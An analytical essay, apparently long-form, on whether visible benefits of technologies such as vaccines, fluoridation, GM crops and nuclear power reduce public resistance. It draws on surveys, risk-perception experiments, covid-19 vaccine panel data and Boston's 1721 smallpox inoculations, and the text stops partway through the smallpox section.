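# Do demonstrated benefits reduce public resistance to a powerful technology?

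## The claim, and how it can be tested

People who promote a new technology often expect public resistance to fade once the technology has visibly worked. Vaccination, water fluoridation and genetically modified crops are old enough to test that expectation, and all three still have many opponents. The widest recent measure comes from the Edelman Trust Institute's *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Special Report* (2026). The institute, a think tank inside the communications firm Edelman, questioned 16,009 people online in 16 countries in February and March 2026. It asked them to mark six health claims true or false, with "don't know" as a third option, and between 25% and 32% marked each one true. Four of the claims bear directly on technologies in long use:

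| Claim, as respondents read it | True | Don't know | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Putting fluoride in the drinking water has no health benefits and can be dangerous" | 32% | 33% | 36% |
| "The risks associated with childhood vaccinations greatly outweigh the potential benefits" | 31% | 18% | 52% |
| "Raw milk is healthier for you than pasteurized milk" | 28% | 28% | 43% |
| "Vaccines are being used as a means of population control" | 25% | 17% | 58% |

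The other two claims were that taking paracetamol in pregnancy can lead to autism in the child (25%) and that animal protein is healthier than plant protein (32%). The protein claim is about diet and has not been settled as false, yet it counts towards the headline figure that 70% of people believe at least one of the six. The percentages cover only 13 countries, because the institute did not put the claims to people in China, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. *‘Staggering’ number of people believe unproven claims about vaccines, raw milk*, in Scientific American, omits this and gives the number of countries as 16. The institute's charts shorten the fluoride claim to "harmful or unhelpful", but respondents saw "and" instead of "or", so anyone who thought fluoride useless but safe had no good answer to pick.

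Edelman's shares are probably too high. In the United States, 26% marked the vaccine claim true. A few months earlier, Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025) put a similar question to 5,111 adults drawn at random from the population. In that survey, 84% said that the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine outweigh its risks, so at most 16% said otherwise or were undecided. The questions differ, but Edelman also sampled differently, by filling quotas from people online.

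Polls that anyone can join for a reward attract people who click through without reading. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested 11,114 respondents to such polls, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. About 7% answered "yes" to at least ten of fifteen yes/no questions, against 1–2% on probability-based panels in an earlier study. In the Edelman survey, "true" was the unorthodox answer all six times, so a habit of agreeing would inflate every figure. Careless respondents also tend to claim to be young. That makes it risky to read much into the age gap on the fluoride claim, which 39% of under-35s accepted, against 24% of people aged 55 and over, or to explain the gap by older people's memories of worse teeth.

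Even sincere answers may be unstable. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, found that people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood, about vaccine side effects for example, often gave a different answer when asked again. Even if the true shares were half the size, they would still be large for technologies with records this long.

### Three technologies and two versions of the claim

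Vaccination trains the immune system on a harmless version or fragment of a germ so that the body can fight off the real one later. If enough people are vaccinated, this also protects the people around them, because the disease has fewer people to infect. The MMR vaccine has been part of routine childhood immunisation in the United States since the 1970s.

Fluoridation means adding a small amount of the mineral fluoride to public drinking water to reduce tooth decay. Everyone on the supply gets it, so a household cannot easily opt out, and a council, a government or local voters decide whether to add it.

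Genetic modification (GM) changes an organism's DNA directly, for example to make a crop resist insects or survive a weedkiller. A 2016 report from the US National Academies described a scientific consensus that GM foods were safe, according to Pew Research Center's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics*. The United States and Brazil grow GM crops on a large scale, while France, Germany and many other European countries have banned growing them.

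A demonstrated benefit is a good effect that has already happened and that people could in principle observe. The strong form of the claim is that demonstrated benefits end opposition, because people resist a technology only until they have seen it work. The weak form is that demonstrated benefits win over some opponents under certain conditions.

In *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, Kahan and Rejeski (2009) criticize an assumption similar to the strong form, that good scientific evidence will shape public opinion and policy without help. They call it the "spontaneous-enlightenment fallacy". The weak form is more plausible. In a passage quoted in *Book Review* (2016) from his history of conflicts over technology, the Harvard scholar Calestous Juma held that people are most likely to oppose a technology when they expect its risks soon and its benefits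 late. If he was right, the arrival of the benefits removes one cause of the opposition.

Some doubters say that results would sway them. The Edelman Trust Institute asked people what would matter to them if a doctor recommended something they seriously doubted. Among those who believed three or more of the six claims, 49% put great weight on stories of the recommendation working for others, compared with 29% of those who believed none. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because the same group rated nearly everything on the list higher, and what people say would persuade them is a poor guide to what does.

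### Three kinds of resistance

Resistance can mean an unfavourable opinion of a technology, a personal refusal to use it, or support for political limits on it. Pew Research Center measured opinion when it surveyed 20 countries and territories in 2019–20 and found that a median of 48% called GM food unsafe to eat and 13% called it safe. Parents who obtain exemptions from school vaccination rules are refusing. The US exemption rate rose from 3.3% to 3.6% in the 2024–25 school year, according to official figures quoted in EMARKETER's *Childhood vaccine doubts increase among US consumers*. Voters who want to keep GM crops out of their country's fields support a political limit. The political dispute over vaccines is mostly about compulsion, so the limit there is on the state's power to require them.

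The three measures give very different numbers for the MMR vaccine in the United States. About one in six Americans do not say that its benefits outweigh its risks, and nearly a third do not support requiring it in public schools, but the exemption rate is below 4%.

Opinion of the vaccine and support for requiring it in schools also change at different times. In Pew polling reported in Axios' *Public trusts childhood vaccines but support for school mandates wanes* (2023), support for the requirement fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2023, yet 88% still said in 2023 that the benefits outweighed the risks. Over the next two years, opinion of the vaccine fell by four points and support for the requirement by only one. Most of the overall decline in support came from Republicans, who went from 79% to 52%.

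Opinion and use can move in opposite directions. In the United States, views of AI have worsened while its use has spread. Similarly, Jennifer Reich, a sociologist who studies parents who reject vaccines, said in CIDRAP's *New global health misinformation survey reveals deep divides* that people who distrust drug companies usually still take a drug if it could save their lives. A claim that resistance fell therefore needs to specify whether it refers to opinion or use.

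### From a benefit to a decision

For a demonstrated benefit to change policy, five things have to happen in order: the benefit occurs, people notice it, they credit the technology with it, they weigh it against their objections, and their changed view affects a decision. The middle three steps happen in individual minds, and the losses at each step multiply. If four in five opponents notice a benefit, four in five of those credit the technology, and four in five of those find that the benefit outweighs their objections, only about half of the opponents (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) change their minds.

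The chain can fail at the first step if the benefit never comes or goes to someone else. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016) argued that conflict intensifies when people think a technology's benefits will go to a small part of society while its risks spread more widely. GM crops are a likely example, since a farmer may save on spraying while the shopper sees no change in the maize.

Benefits are hardest to notice when a technology prevents harm. A child who does not catch measles looks like any other healthy child, and nobody feels a cavity that did not form.

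People may notice an improvement but credit something else, such as cleaner homes or better toothpaste. In Pew's 2025 survey, 65% of Americans said childhood vaccines do a great deal or quite a bit to protect the local community from serious illness. About a third did not say this, some fifty years after the MMR vaccine became routine.

Showing that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks does not reduce resistance when people object to something else. 84% of Americans think MMR's benefits outweigh its risks, but only 69% support the school requirement, so at least 15% accept the vaccine's benefits without supporting the requirement. More evidence that the vaccine works is unlikely to change their minds. EMARKETER cites a Pew finding that 30% would leave childhood vaccination to parents even if that creates health risks for others, which suggests that many people who accept the benefits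 but not the requirement object to the compulsion.

A change in public opinion must then get past the veto points, the places in a political system where a proposal can be stopped. In August 2025 Taiwan held a referendum on restarting its Maanshan nuclear plant, and the proposal failed even though 74% of valid votes were in favour. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports that it needed "yes" votes from a quarter of all eligible voters, about 5.0 million people, and received 4.3 million. Plans for the restart still moved forward. Legislators had already changed the law in May 2025 to let old reactors run for up to 20 more years, the state power company applied in March 2026, and by September the regulator had completed its technical review, with final approval pending, as Focus Taiwan reported. Neither a failed vote nor a policy change is therefore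 a reliable sign of whether public opinion has shifted.

### What each kind of study can show

The simplest evidence is a pair of polls, one before the benefit appeared and one after, with the same question put to fresh samples. Polls like these show whether a population has moved. They give no reason for the movement, and other events usually crowd into the gap. The fall in support for school vaccine requirements between 2019 and 2025 straddles the covid-19 pandemic. Taiwan's return to nuclear power coincided with worry about fuel supplies during a conflict in the Middle East, as Nuclear Engineering International noted, so it would be rash to put it down to the plants' good record. (The Edelman survey's true-or-false figures are a single snapshot and cannot show a trend at all, although some of the coverage read one into them.)

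Changes to survey questions are a less obvious source of error. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site friendly to GM crops, published an analysis of European Union surveys in which concern about GM food was much lower in 2019 than in 2005 in most member states. But the EU had redesigned the 2019 survey, and *Europeans on today's food issues* (2019), from the EU's food safety agency, EFSA, claimed only "some useful comparisons" with earlier rounds. Question format also matters within a single year. When the 2010 survey let people name their food worries unprompted, 8% mentioned GM.

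A panel study re-interviews the same people, which shows who changed their minds and whether they began using the technology before or after they came to like it. But with instability of the kind Graham found, some people who seem to have been won over will only have answered differently on a different day. Panels also don't remove the problem of self-selection, since people choose whether to use a technology and those who do may have viewed it more favorably from the start.

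An experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, shows how self-selection can mislead. Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology liked it, and some researchers inferred that the rest would like it too as they learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) calls this the "familiarity hypothesis". The fuller working paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008), reports the same pattern, with 81% of people familiar with nanotechnology thinking its benefits would outweigh its risks, against 47% of the unfamiliar. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease, private guns and the internet, and reading about nanotechnology is unlikely to have caused that.

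In a survey experiment, chance decided who got which information about nanotechnology. About 1,500 people read only a bare definition, and about 350 others also read a paragraph on its possible benefits and another on its possible risks. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores favouring the benefits. The average was 2.66 without the extra paragraphs and 2.65 with them, but the effect differed by people's values. People who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom scored 0.16 higher if they had read the paragraphs, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility scored 0.16 lower.

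Random assignment rules out self-selection. Kahan and colleagues point out that people questioned before and after a lesson may change their answers just to seem open-minded, and comparing separate groups avoids this problem. The result is still only modest evidence against the strong form of the claim. The shifts were small, and the paragraphs described benefits that nanotechnology might bring, so the experiment tested reactions to promised rather than demonstrated benefits. Kahan and Rejeski conceded that the conditions were remote from real nanotechnology research.

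Natural experiments are more realistic. A border, a lottery or a staggered rollout gives a technology to some people and not to others for reasons unrelated to their opinions, and researchers compare the two groups. This is the best design for learning how a real benefit affects attitudes, but clean cases are scarce because places that adopt a technology early tend to be places that wanted it. Spain, for example, grows GM maize commercially, and its support for GM food was among the highest in Europe to begin with. That support fell by 20% in five years, according to *Eurobarometer* (2010) by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops. The fall counts against the idea that having a technology close by is enough to win people over. But support had further to fall in Spain than in most of Europe, and few Spaniards outside farming had a chance to see what the maize did for the people who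 grew it.

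## How perceived benefit changes the judgement of risk

People seldom judge a technology's benefits and risks separately. When they come to see a technology as more useful, they often come to see it as safer too, without having learned anything about its safety. A demonstrated benefit could therefore reduce resistance both by giving people more reason to support the technology and by making its risks seem smaller.

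In the world, risk and benefit tend to rise together. Useful things can be dangerous or safe, but few things are both dangerous and useless, because people ban them. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) makes this argument and points out that survey respondents see less benefit where they see more risk. They tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit.

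Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, connected the tendency to see beneficial activities as less risky with people's overall opinion of each activity. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite. This work led to an explanation called the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling because it is quicker than weighing the pros and cons.

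A less emotional explanation is that someone asked how risky nuclear power is might work out how bad it is on balance and give that as the answer. If they also answered the benefit question with how good it is on balance, the two ratings would move in opposite directions even if they had reasoned carefully. Researchers had to run experiments to tell the explanations apart.

### Changing one judgement by informing the other

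Finucane and colleagues first tested the effect of time pressure. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, and gave about half of them only five seconds per rating. Time pressure leaves less room for analysis, so if feelings produce the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, that relationship should get stronger. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was slightly stronger under time pressure, at −0.45 compared with −0.33 without it (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Fluoridation showed a larger gap. Across students, the correlation between its perceived risk and benefit was −0.68 in the hurried group and −0.33 in the other, although groups this small give only rough figures for any single item.

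Their second experiment bears more directly on demonstrated benefits. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student was randomly assigned texts describing high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The texts about benefits contained no information about risks, so a student who judged purely analytically would have had no reason to change the risk rating after reading them.

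On average, the high-benefit texts lowered judged risk for all three technologies. As an example of the size of such effects, the low-risk text on nuclear power lowered judged risk from 7.48 to 6.61, and judged benefit, which the text did not cover, rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual students' ratings were much less consistent than the averages. Only 50% of the texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction, while 33% left it unchanged and 16% moved it the wrong way. When a text did work, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases and against the prediction in 23%. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than one in four attempts (0.50 × 0.45 = 0.23).

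The texts also show that perceived benefit can change while the real benefit stays the same. In the high-benefit version, nuclear power supplied "a substantial proportion" of US electricity, while in the low-benefit version the same power plants supplied "only a small percentage".

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. For each text, the table gives the average change in the rating of risk or benefit, whichever the text did not cover.

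| Text | Rating it did not cover | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |

Information about benefits alone made the technologies seem less risky, by about six tenths of a point on a ten-point scale. But if one feeling governed ratings of both risk and benefit, the low-benefit texts should have raised judged risk, and they didn't. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may stir feelings more than benefits do, or that people know useless technologies are rarely dangerous. The risk texts also changed perceived benefit more than the benefit texts changed perceived risk. A safety scare may therefore reduce a technology's perceived benefit more than a success reduces its perceived risk, although the risk texts may just have been more striking.

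Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment showed that changing one rating alters the other through people's feelings. But Merk and Pönitzsch (2016), in *The role of affect in attitude formation toward new technologies*, surveyed people about cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and found that feelings mattered more to people's opinions of the idea than perceived risks and benefits did. For the claim that benefits reduce resistance, it is enough that seeing more benefit leads people to see less risk, whatever the mechanism.

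A bigger limitation is that each participant in the analysis had read about either risks or benefits, but not both. Efendic and colleagues excluded 192 people who had read about both, because their answers could not be used to isolate the effect of either. Outside a laboratory, people usually hear about both. In the nanotechnology experiment that gave readers a paragraph on each, the average judgement hardly changed.

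### Benefits and acceptance of food technologies

Rating a technology as less risky is not the same as accepting it. In *Are risk or benefit perceptions more important for public acceptance*, Bearth and Siegrist (2016) combined 26 studies of food technologies to estimate the correlations between acceptance, perceived benefit and perceived risk. They used a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ from study to study. All three correlations varied a great deal, so a pooled average would be a poor guide to any particular technology.

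*Exploring motivations, information behavior, perceptions, and intentions among dietary supplement users* reports a survey of about 800 people in Germany who take supplements. Their attitude to supplements correlated more strongly with perceived benefit (0.41) than with perceived risk (−0.18). But the correlations might be different in a sample that included people who avoid supplements.

Correlations like these do not show cause and effect. People may accept a technology because they see a benefit in it, or they may see a benefit because they want to justify having already accepted it. The affect heuristic suggests a third possibility, that a general liking for the technology leads people both to accept it and to see benefits in it.

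An experiment on tomatoes has the same problem. In *Genome-edited versus genetically-modified tomatoes*, Bearth, Kaptan and Kessler (2022) questioned 505 people in Switzerland and 490 in the UK. Everyone read about a tomato that scientists had made keep longer by inserting a foreign gene, and then about one they had made keep longer by editing the plant's genes. After each text, participants rated whether farmers and producers should use the technique and whether they would buy and eat the tomato. Bearth and colleagues averaged the answers into an acceptance score from 1 to 11.

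The technique made little difference. Swiss participants averaged 4.2 for the modified tomato and 4.4 for the edited one, and British participants averaged 5.4 and 5.6. Everyone read about the modified tomato first, so the order may explain some of this small gap.

The best predictor of acceptance was how desirable people found a longer shelf life. For each extra point on that 11-point scale, acceptance was 0.45 points higher for the modified tomato and 0.50 higher for the edited one, after adjusting for country, trust, feelings about biotechnology and other factors. Two people five points apart on shelf life would differ by more than two points in acceptance, about ten times the difference in acceptance between the two techniques.

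But this part of the study was correlational. Every text offered the same benefit, and Bearth and colleagues measured how much people valued it instead of varying it. They also asked about shelf life after the acceptance questions, so people who had just rejected both tomatoes had a reason to play down the benefit. The result fits the idea that a relevant benefit increases acceptance, but a proper test would offer different benefits to randomly assigned groups.

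There is evidence that influence also runs the other way, because people value the same benefit less when it comes from genetic modification. For example, they think a rich harvest is worth less to the farmer if the crop is genetically modified than if it is conventionally bred, apparently because they see modification as unnatural. Some people see no benefit at all. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report by EFSA, describes an analysis of a European survey on GM food in which 60% of respondents belonged to a "sceptical" group who saw only risks.

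### Why the same evidence converts some people and not others

A simple rule helps to show when a change in perceived benefit or risk changes a decision. A person accepts a technology when:

benefit weight × perceived benefit > risk weight × perceived risk + threshold

The weights reflect how much the person cares about the benefit and the risk. The threshold is how far the weighted benefit must exceed the weighted risk before they accept the technology. They may require this margin because, for instance, they dislike change or object to compulsion. One person can have different thresholds for approving of a vaccine, using it and requiring it of others. People who say that no benefit would change their mind have, in effect, an infinite threshold.

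Suppose five people see the same evidence that a technology works. For each person, perceived benefit rises by 1 point and perceived risk falls by 0.6, close to the spillover that Efendic and colleagues found. The score below is the left side of the rule minus the right, so a person accepts the technology when the score is above zero. All weights are 1, except the last person's weight on risk, which is 2. The starting values are invented.

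| Person | Benefit | Risk | Threshold | Score before | Score after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1.0 | +0.6 | Changes to accept |
| Firmly opposed | 3 | 8 | 2 | −7.0 | −5.4 | Still refuses |
| Already in favour | 8 | 3 | 2 | +3.0 | +4.6 | Still accepts |
| High threshold | 6 | 5 | 5 | −4.0 | −2.4 | Still refuses |
| Counts risk double | 6 | 5 | 2 | −6.0 | −3.8 | Still refuses |

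All five people think better of the technology than before, but only the undecided person changes their decision, and they would not have done so without the spillover to perceived risk. If the evidence had raised perceived benefit by 1 point and left perceived risk unchanged, their score would have reached exactly zero, which is not enough to change the decision.

The number of people the evidence converts depends on how many started just below zero. If the scores in a population are spread evenly from −8 to +8, a shift of 1.6 points converts 10% of people. If the population is split into two camps, one below −4 and the other above +4, the same shift converts nobody, even though ratings in a poll would clearly improve. Bad news that lowered scores by the same amount would lose as many people from just above zero as the good news had won from just below it.

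### Trust in the messenger

In the example, everyone fully believed the evidence. Most people learn about a technology's benefits from a company, a government or a scientist, and discount the news if they distrust the source. If the undecided person believes only half of the evidence, their score rises by 0.8 instead of 1.6 and stops at −0.2, so they still refuse. They would accept only if they believed more than about 63% of it.

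Larger bodies of evidence also suggest that trust matters. *Science Literacy or Value Predisposition?*, a meta-analysis of research on nuclear energy, found that trust was substantially related to perceived benefits, perceived risks and acceptance. In the tomato study, people who found the text and its source more credible were more accepting. Each additional point on a five-point credibility scale was associated with 0.35 more points of acceptance for the modified tomato and 0.57 more for the edited one. It is again unclear whether credibility increased acceptance, since people may find a text credible because they agree with it.

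Bearth and colleagues randomly varied whether participants read that scientists had high certainty or high uncertainty in their conclusion about safety, which affects how far people can rely on the evidence. With everything else held equal, the uncertain version lowered acceptance by 0.31 points for the modified tomato and 0.57 for the edited one. Whether participants were asked to imagine the text in an online newspaper or on a food blog made little difference. This is weak evidence that the source doesn't matter, because many participants read no food blogs and the study came from universities, which they may have trusted either way.

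Trust depends on beliefs about both competence and motives. A shopper can believe a food company knows how to make safe products and still suspect it of hiding their drawbacks. A successful demonstration mostly reduces doubts about competence.

People who experience a benefit themselves rely less on others to tell them about it. This is one reason to expect demonstrated benefits to have more effect than promised ones, but it applies more to some benefits than others. A patient can feel a painkiller work, but learns about prevented harm mostly from other people's statistics.

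### Brief reactions and lasting change

Critics can fairly object that these experiments captured only immediate reactions, since the Oregon students and the online participants gave their second ratings within minutes of reading a paragraph. Neither experiment had a comparison group that rated everything twice without reading anything, so some participants may also have changed their answers just to seem open-minded, as Kahan and colleagues warned.

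The wish to seem open-minded could easily change the rating that the text was about, but it is less clear why it would change the one that the text left out. Efendic and colleagues also excluded participants who had guessed the hypothesis. The spillover from benefit to risk is therefore probably real, but the experiments don't show how long it lasts.

Research on food technologies has not filled the gap. Collingwood Environmental Planning's *A rapid evidence assessment of consumer views on emerging food technologies* (2020), written for the UK's Food Standards Agency, drew on 93 documents and still called for research on the long-term effect of information on perceived risks and benefits, and on what people actually buy and eat. Experiments in which shoppers spend real money on modified food come closer to measuring actual behaviour, but a single purchase also shows only a brief reaction.

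The experiments could also understate the effect of a benefit. Reading that nuclear power reduces oil imports is a weaker experience than recovering from an illness thanks to a new drug, and people who live with a benefit see evidence of it repeatedly.

The little long-run evidence available differs from the experimental results. *Public perceptions of agri-food applications of genetic modification*, a meta-analysis of 70 articles, did find an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit across regions, with Europeans seeing more risk and less benefit in genetic modification than North Americans and Asians did. Over time, however, both perceptions increased. This comparison is between studies of different people, so it cannot show how any individual's views changed. But if both perceptions rise by the same amount in someone who weights them equally, that person's score under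 the threshold rule does not change. In that case, the public could learn about a technology's benefits for years without becoming more willing to accept it.

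## Waiting to see how others fare

Some people wait to see how a new technology works out for others before deciding whether to accept it. This group should be the easiest to persuade by demonstrating benefits, because its members say they will decide based on results. Pollsters could test this with the covid-19 vaccines by asking people about their plans before the rollout and then finding out what the same people did.

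### Visible results and small trials

Rogers (2003), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a standard work on how new ideas and products spread, named two properties that help people learn from use. Observability is how easily others can see an innovation's results. Trialability is how far people can try it in a small way before committing themselves. Hybrid maize had plenty of the second. Every farmer in a study in Iowa planted it on part of his land first, and the typical farmer took many years to switch completely. Solar water heaters are easy to observe, and Rogers reported that in California three or four households on one block often had them while many other blocks had none. (Neighbours also tend to have similar incomes and similar roofs, so the clusters are weaker evidence than he took them for.)

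Rogers also held that most people rely less on scientific studies of an innovation than on the opinions of people like themselves who already use it. Statistically, that is a poor way to learn about rare harms. If a harm has occurred in none of *n* cases, its true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, by a common rule of thumb. So if twenty vaccinated friends have had no serious reaction, the risk of one could still be about 15%. If 20,000 people took the vaccine in a trial without a case of some harm, the risk of that harm would be below about 1 in 6,700. The friends' experience adds almost no evidence to such a trial, but people who would discount a drug company's figures may believe a friend.

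Even a clear result can go unused for a long time. Rogers's example is scurvy, which killed more sailors on early long voyages than war did. In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships, and they stayed healthy. On the other three, 110 of 278 men had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The British Navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795. Other remedies had their own champions, and the sailors, who had the most to gain, did not make the decision.

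People can't try a vaccine on a small scale first, but they can learn about its risks by seeing how others fare. Most side effects appear within days, and people can ask those they know whether they had any. Other people's vaccinations may reveal little about the benefit, which is an illness that never comes. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, argued that preventive measures spread slowly partly because their rewards are delayed.

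### Who was waiting for the covid-19 vaccines

KFF (2020), a US organisation that researches health policy, asked a national sample in December 2020 when they would get a covid-19 vaccine. The largest group, 39%, wanted to wait "to see how it is working for other people". KFF repeated the question throughout 2021.

| Survey | Had received a dose | Wait and see | Only if required | Definitely not |
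|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 0% | 39% | 9% | 15% |
| January 2021 | 6% | 31% | 7% | 13% |
| February 2021 | 18% | 22% | 7% | 15% |
| May 2021 | 62% | 12% | 7% | 13% |
| September 2021 | 72% | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| November 2021 | just under 75% | 6% | 3% | 14% |

In KFF's surveys, the wait-and-see share had fallen by almost half by February and was lower still in May. The "definitely not" share stayed between 12% and 15% all year.

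The first part of the fall came too early to be the result of people seeing that the vaccine was safe. In January, only 6% of adults had received a dose, and 60% of those waiting did not know anyone who had, according to KFF's profile of the group. The shift also varied by party. Between December and January, the share who had received the vaccine or wanted it as soon as possible rose from 47% to 64% among Democrats and from 30% to 45% among independents, but only from 28% to 32% among Republicans. Joe Biden was about to take office, and that may have mattered more than anything people had observed.

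In KFF's January survey, 52% of people who wanted the vaccine as soon as possible knew someone who had been vaccinated, compared with 29% of those who would get it only if required. But early doses went largely to health workers, and people in households earning $90,000 or more were about twice as likely as those in households earning under $40,000 to have been vaccinated or to know someone who had. Income, occupation or having like-minded friends could therefore explain the difference.

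### What the same people did five months later

Surveying the same people twice avoids some of these problems. In June 2021, KFF invited 1,009 people who had answered a survey in mid-January to take another, and 878 did. KFF then compared their plans in January with what they had done by June.

| Plan in January | People in the panel | Vaccinated by June |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | 395 | 92% |
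| Wait and see | 242 | 54% |
| Only if required, or definitely not | 168 | 24% |

The last two figures have margins of error of about 8 and 10 percentage points, but the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

At these rates, nearly four in five converts had been waiting, and the rest had been reluctant. In the January telephone survey, 31% of adults were waiting and 20% were reluctant (7% would get the vaccine only if required, and 13% would definitely not). If 54% of the first group and 24% of the second got vaccinated, converts made up 0.31 × 0.54 + 0.20 × 0.24 = 0.215 of all adults, close to KFF's own figure of 21% from the panel.

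However, almost half of the wait-and-see group was still unvaccinated in June, when more than 60% of the country had received a vaccine. About four in ten unvaccinated people who remained open to the vaccine planned to wait more than another year. Only 9% of all unvaccinated people felt more motivated to get vaccinated than in January, while about a quarter felt less motivated. Some people who said they would "wait and see" may have been politely refusing.

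Most of the people who had waited and then got vaccinated did so within the two months before the June survey. This is what we'd expect if they were watching how others fared, but some may have been waiting to become eligible, since the wait-and-see group was young and many American adults only became eligible in April.

### What changed their minds

KFF asked the converts to say in their own words what had persuaded them. About a quarter said they had seen others, especially friends and family, get vaccinated without side effects. A 32-year-old man from South Carolina said, "No one was dying." Another 11% mentioned a doctor or other health provider, 8% mentioned pressure from friends and family, and 3% wanted to visit relatives safely.

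The first group had seen no harm come to their friends. In terms of the threshold rule in the previous section, this mainly lowered the perceived risk, and the perceived benefit may already have been high enough.

People had not foreseen how much other people's experience would matter to them. In January, 66% of the wait-and-see group said that hearing the vaccine was highly effective would make them more likely to get it, and only 37% said the same about a close friend or relative getting vaccinated. These predictions are not strictly comparable with people's later explanations of their decisions, since hearing that a friend has been vaccinated is different from seeing the friend well a month later. People may also be little better at explaining past decisions than at predicting future ones.

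Other initially hesitant people got vaccinated because of rules. Some mentioned that travel or restaurants had become easier for vaccinated people. Among those who had been reluctant in January, travel and job requirements were among the most common reasons, so that group's 24% vaccination rate is weak evidence of whether results persuaded people. People can comply with a requirement without changing their opinion. Even in the wait-and-see group, those who got vaccinated were less likely to feel relieved than those who had been eager (14% against 29%) and more likely to feel neutral or no different (19% against 5%).

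Compulsion became more common later in the year. The share of workers whose employers required the vaccine rose from 9% in the summer to 29% in KFF's November survey. KFF's September survey asked people vaccinated since the start of June for their major reasons, and they could give several:

| Major reason for getting vaccinated | Share |
|---|---|
| Rising cases from the Delta variant | 39% |
| Local hospitals filling up | 38% |
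| Knowing someone who fell seriously ill or died of covid-19 | 36% |
| Taking part in activities that required it, such as travel | 35% |
| Employer required it | 19% |
| Pressure from family and friends | 19% |
| Full approval of the Pfizer vaccine | 15% |

When they had to choose one main reason, 35% chose one of the three about the disease, 13% chose activities and 8% chose their employer. These people had also learned from what happened to others, but they had seen the harm the virus did. KFF's president, Drew Altman, said that "nothing motivates people to get vaccinated quite like" seeing someone close to them fall ill or die. That motive weakens when a disease becomes rare, which may have contributed to the later decline in support for childhood vaccination.

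### People who saw side effects

Watching others can also put people off. By June, about 6% of all adults had gone from wanting the vaccine soon or planning to wait to saying they would get it only if required or not at all. Many gave side effects as the reason. A woman in California had seen her husband suffer "a lot of side effects", and a man who had wanted the vaccine as soon as possible lost interest after people told him how ill it had made them.

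For comparison, the quarter of converts who cited other people's good experiences made up about 5% of all adults (0.25 × 0.21). Neither number exactly measures the effect of watching others. Some of the 6% had decided that the pandemic was exaggerated, and good experiences probably reassured many converts who gave a different reason. But the comparison weakens the idea that seeing how others fared moved people almost entirely towards vaccination.

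In January, 60% of the wait-and-see group had already said that hearing about a small number of serious allergic reactions would make them less likely to get vaccinated. Half said the same about common short-term effects such as pain or fever.

People also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. In September, 71% of unvaccinated adults took the news about booster doses as a sign that the vaccines were not working as well as promised, while 62% of all adults took it as a sign that scientists were still finding ways to improve them. Infections among vaccinated people divided opinion in the same way. By then most people who found the evidence convincing had been vaccinated, so those who remained unvaccinated were the hardest to convince.

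### Boston's smallpox inoculations

Three older cases show what happens when the risks are larger or the evidence is harder to see. The earliest is inoculation, a more dangerous precursor to vaccination. A doctor put matter from a smallpox sore into a cut in a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a milder case and then immunity.

Smallpox reached Boston in 1721, after 19 years in which the colony had hardly seen it. *The Story of Smallpox in Massachusetts* (Woodward, 1932) reports that it infected 5,759 of about 12,000 inhabitants and killed 844. The minister Cotton Mather had read about inoculation in Turkey and heard about it from Onesimus, an African man he enslaved, who had been inoculated. Mather urged the town's doctors to try it. Only Zabdiel Boylston agreed, and he began with his six-year-old son. Other doctors condemned him, and a mob was furious that he was giving people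 smallpox when they might have escaped it.

James Lind Library's *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* reports 6 deaths among 282 inoculated people (2.1%), compared with a death rate of 14.7% among those who caught the disease naturally. This sevenfold difference overstates the advantage of choosing inoculation, because a person who declined might never catch smallpox. About 7% of the whole town died of smallpox (844 of 12,000), roughly three times the death rate from inoculation. The risk was higher than 7% for people who had never had smallpox, because survivors of earlier epidemics were safe.

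Opponents said it was unfair to compare inoculated patients with people who caught smallpox naturally. Isaac Massey, a London apothecary, argued in 1723 that doctors inoculated patients who were better off and better cared for. He claimed that with equal care, natural smallpox would kill no more than one in forty, or 2.5%, barely worse than inoculation. His number was a guess, but he was right that the two groups should be alike, according to the James Lind Library's account of the English figures. Doctors later achieved this by assigning patients at random.

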